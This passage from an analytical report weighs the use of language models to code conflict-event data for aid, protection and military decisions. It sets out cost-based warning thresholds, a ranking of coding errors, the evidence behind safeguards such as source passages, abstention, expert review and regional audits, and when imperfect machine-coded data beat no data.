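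### When an error changes a decision

Whether a coding error matters depends partly on how close a forecast is to the point at which someone would act. That point follows from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of serious violence, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss:

expected cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × *F*

expected cost of waiting = *p* × *M*

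Acting is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*. Rearranging gives the warning threshold:

act when *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Suppose an aid agency is deciding whether to move supplies towards a district. If a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and a miss causes a loss of 9, the probability threshold for moving them is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.10.

| Forecast probability | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
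|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.08 | Act |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Either |
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.72 | Wait |

If the true probability is 0.12 but missing attacks lower the forecast to 0.08, the agency waits when it should act. Across 100 such districts, waiting would lead to 12 misses and a loss of 108 units, compared with 88 false alarms and a loss of 88 units if the agency acted in all of them. An error that lowered a forecast from 0.60 to 0.40 would be five times as large but would not change the decision.

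An agency that knows its forecasts are too low can compensate by lowering its threshold for action. If forecasts for remote districts are usually two-thirds of the true probability, a threshold of 0.10 should drop to about 0.067 there (0.10 × ⅔), and a forecast of 0.08 would be enough to act on. This works only if the agency has a good estimate of the undercount and the undercount stays the same when the fighting moves.

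The loss from a miss should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. If supplies could prevent half of that harm, *M* falls from 9 to 4.5 and the threshold rises to 0.18. The agency should then wait whether the probability is 0.12 or 0.08, so the undercount does not change the decision.

The harms from false alarms and misses are hard to agree on, partly because they fall on different people. A false alarm uses up the agency's budget, while villagers suffer most from a miss, so an agency that considers only its own losses will set the threshold too high. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people also blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. Even a forecast well above the threshold may not lead to action. The Center on International Cooperation's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace*,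 a report on a June 2026 conference, discusses the trust, accountability and political will needed to make warnings actionable.

When the decision is whether to attack a suspected armed group, striking the wrong people can do more harm than failing to strike. If the first error does 9 units of harm and the second does 1, the threshold for striking is a probability of 0.90. A planted report that raises the probability from 0.85 to 0.92 would then change the decision, while an undercount that lowers it from 0.12 to 0.08 would not.

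### Which errors are worst

Nobody appears to have measured the harm that each kind of coding error causes, so any ranking involves judgement. The ranking below, where 1 is the worst, places an error higher if it can reverse a serious decision and if ordinary checks are likely to miss it.

| Error | How easy it is to notice | Aid delivery | Protection work | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed rural escalation | Very hard, because there is no record to check | 1 | 2 | 5 |
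| Planted or slanted report | Hard, because the record matches its source | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong perpetrator | Hard if the label fits expectations | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| False calm from delay | Fairly easy, because the latest weeks are always incomplete | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Invented death toll | Easy if someone compares it with the source | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Duplicated attacks | Fairly easy, by comparing dates and places | 5 | 6 | 6 |

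In aid delivery, the worst errors are those that hide need. When a model or its sources miss a rural escalation, nobody sends food or medical teams, and there is no false record for a reviewer to find. A reporting delay can have the same effect for a few weeks, but analysts can allow for it. Duplicated attacks and invented deaths may send supplies to the wrong place, but staff may notice the mistake when they arrive. Misidentifying the perpetrator usually matters least, because a family that has fled an attack needs food whoever attacked it. But aid workers negotiating safe passage need to know which group controls the road.

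Protection work includes documenting abuses and assessing asylum claims, where the perpetrator's identity can decide a case. If an applicant says that soldiers burned down her village but the summary an official reads blames rebels, the official may conclude that she is lying. A model can do similar damage even when it names the right group, by coding an attack on civilians as a battle. Small models in the West African study sometimes recognised fewer attacks by state forces than by armed groups, though not consistently. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* adds that wrongly blaming non-state groups could make a government crackdown look objectively justified. Delay ranks lower because an asylum hearing may concern events from two years ago.

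In military use, planted reports rank first because an opponent can design them to cause a particular mistake. An armed group might falsely announce that a rival had massacred villagers, hoping an army would attack the rival. A model could code this report perfectly, with a link to the original text, and still produce a false record. If five websites copy the announcement, the false claim also appears to have five sources. An invented death toll ranks third because an army may use it to justify retaliation. Missed rural attacks rank lower, on the assumption that an army has its own patrols, drones and informants. For peacekeepers protecting villagers, the ranking would be closer to the one for aid delivery.

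### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The simplest safeguard is to attach the supporting text to each record. *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* (Zhang and Oussalah, 2026) tested this on humanitarian reports about cash assistance. Three commercial models extracted each reported effect of the assistance and the passage that supported it, then used the passage to judge the effect's direction and strength. On 100 expert-annotated reports, adding the passages raised the models' overall scores by 0.9 to 3.7 percentage points.

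Asking a narrower question helped far more. When Zhang and Oussalah told the models to extract only the effects of cash assistance, scores rose by 18 to 28 points. The average number of effects Qwen-Plus extracted per report fell from 13.8 to 2.8, close to the experts' 2.2. A conflict project could similarly ask only about attacks on civilians in one district. Zhang and Oussalah did not test whether the passages help a reviewer catch mistakes, and they warn against basing operational decisions on the output alone.

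Source links help most against invented death tolls and least against planted reports. For slanted sources, UCDP's records have a useful field that names whoever first supplied the information, such as police, eyewitnesses or a rebel spokesman. An analyst can use it to find every event that relies on one side's account. Projects should also keep a copy of the source text where copyright allows. Högbladh reports that news archives' article identifiers have changed several times, so UCDP does not rely on them.

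Abstention means leaving a value blank or marking it as doubtful. UCDP's coders do this with flags, but a record shows only the most serious doubt, so if both the warring parties and the death toll are uncertain, the flag covers only the parties. The evidence that language models can abstain reliably is weak. In the GTD tests, every model filled in most of the facts that experts could not find in the articles, despite instructions to leave them out.

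Blank values can also lead an agency to undercount deaths. Suppose ten attacks have known death tolls that add up to 60, and a model leaves the toll blank for five more. Treating the blanks as zeros gives a total of 60, but if the five attacks were about as deadly as the others, the total would be nearer 90. An agency should therefore represent the blanks as a range in its forecast, or send them to someone who can investigate.

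Expert review has the most practical support. ACCORD's staff found invented details because they checked the summaries, and ACLED puts each event through several rounds of review before publishing it. But reviewers have limited time, and the experiments on police officers suggest they may accept whatever they expected to see. Having reviewers write down their own answer before they see the model's would at least show how often they change it afterward.

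Agencies can use the warning threshold to choose which records to review. An analyst can remove a doubtful record, or double its death toll, and run the forecast again. If either change moves a district's forecast across the threshold, for example from 0.12 to 0.08, an expert should check the record before anyone makes a decision. A possible duplicate in a district at 0.60 can wait, because removing it is unlikely to bring the forecast below the threshold. Reviewers should also look for missed attacks among the articles that the model rejected.

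Audits by region and language are the main way to find uneven errors, and the gaps described in earlier sections are good reason to do them. These audits need large samples. If a model finds 70 of 100 attacks that experts identified in one language, the 95% margin of error on its recall is about 9 percentage points. If it finds 14 of 20, the margin is about 20 points, too wide to tell a serious weakness from a minor one. If only 2% of articles describe attacks, experts would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen articles in each language to find 100 that do.

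Testing a model against an existing dataset would be cheaper than labelling a new sample, but the licence may not allow it. ACLED's terms restrict the use of its data to test AI systems, even for academic purposes, if the work creates a substitute for ACLED or breaks its other rules. They also forbid using the data as a benchmark for a similar dataset, and ACLED alone decides what the terms mean. ACLED has good reason to protect data that is expensive to produce, but the people best placed to audit a rival machine-coded dataset may need its permission or their own labelled sample.

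Using the same model version throughout a project prevents an unannounced update from creating a false trend, and it lets auditors test the model that produced the records. It doesn't correct errors that version has made from the start. An old version may also have less information about new armed groups, so the project still has to supply current lists of groups and plan for replacing the model.

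### When the alternative is late data or none

Human-coded data are not always available when an agency has to decide. Hart describes pressure on ACLED from costs, funding cuts and crackdowns on independent reporting, and notes that details such as death tolls often change after the first reports. An imperfect model may then be better than nothing. Suppose violence is about to escalate in five of 100 districts, and the weights are again 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss. Machine-coded warnings catch 60% of the escalations and raise false alarms in 10% of the other 95 districts.

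| Information available | Escalations missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agency never acts | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| Machine-coded data | 2 | 9.5 | 27.5 |
| Human-coded data that arrive in time | 1 | 4.75 | 13.75 |
| Human-coded data that arrive too late | 5 | 0 | 45 |

The human-coded warning in this example catches 80% of escalations with half as many false alarms as the machine-coded warning, so it is clearly better, but only if it arrives before the decision. Otherwise, the agency can cut its losses by almost 40% by using the machine-coded warning.

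This advantage disappears where the model is weakest. If all five escalations are in remote districts and the model catches only one, the total loss is 45.5, slightly worse than having no data. With these losses and rates, the model is worth using only if it catches more than 21% of escalations (9.5 ÷ 45). It could exceed that threshold nationally but fall below it in the districts where people most need help. The University of Maryland's *AI Can Help Predict Food Crises, but Experts Advise Caution* similarly warns that famine forecasts based on algorithms alone risk serious errors in conflict zones and places with little data.

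An agency can also check a machine-coded warning before it commits supplies. In the example, the model raises 12.5 alerts on average, three real and 9.5 false. Suppose a call to a local partner costs 0.1 units and always reveals whether an alert is real. The calls cost 1.25 units and keep the agency from responding to false alerts, so the total falls from 27.5 to 19.25. Real calls would be less reliable, especially where fighting has cut the phone lines. Even with perfect calls, 18 of the remaining 19.25 units come from the two escalations that the model missed. To find those, the agency would also have to call partners in districts where the model had raised no alert.
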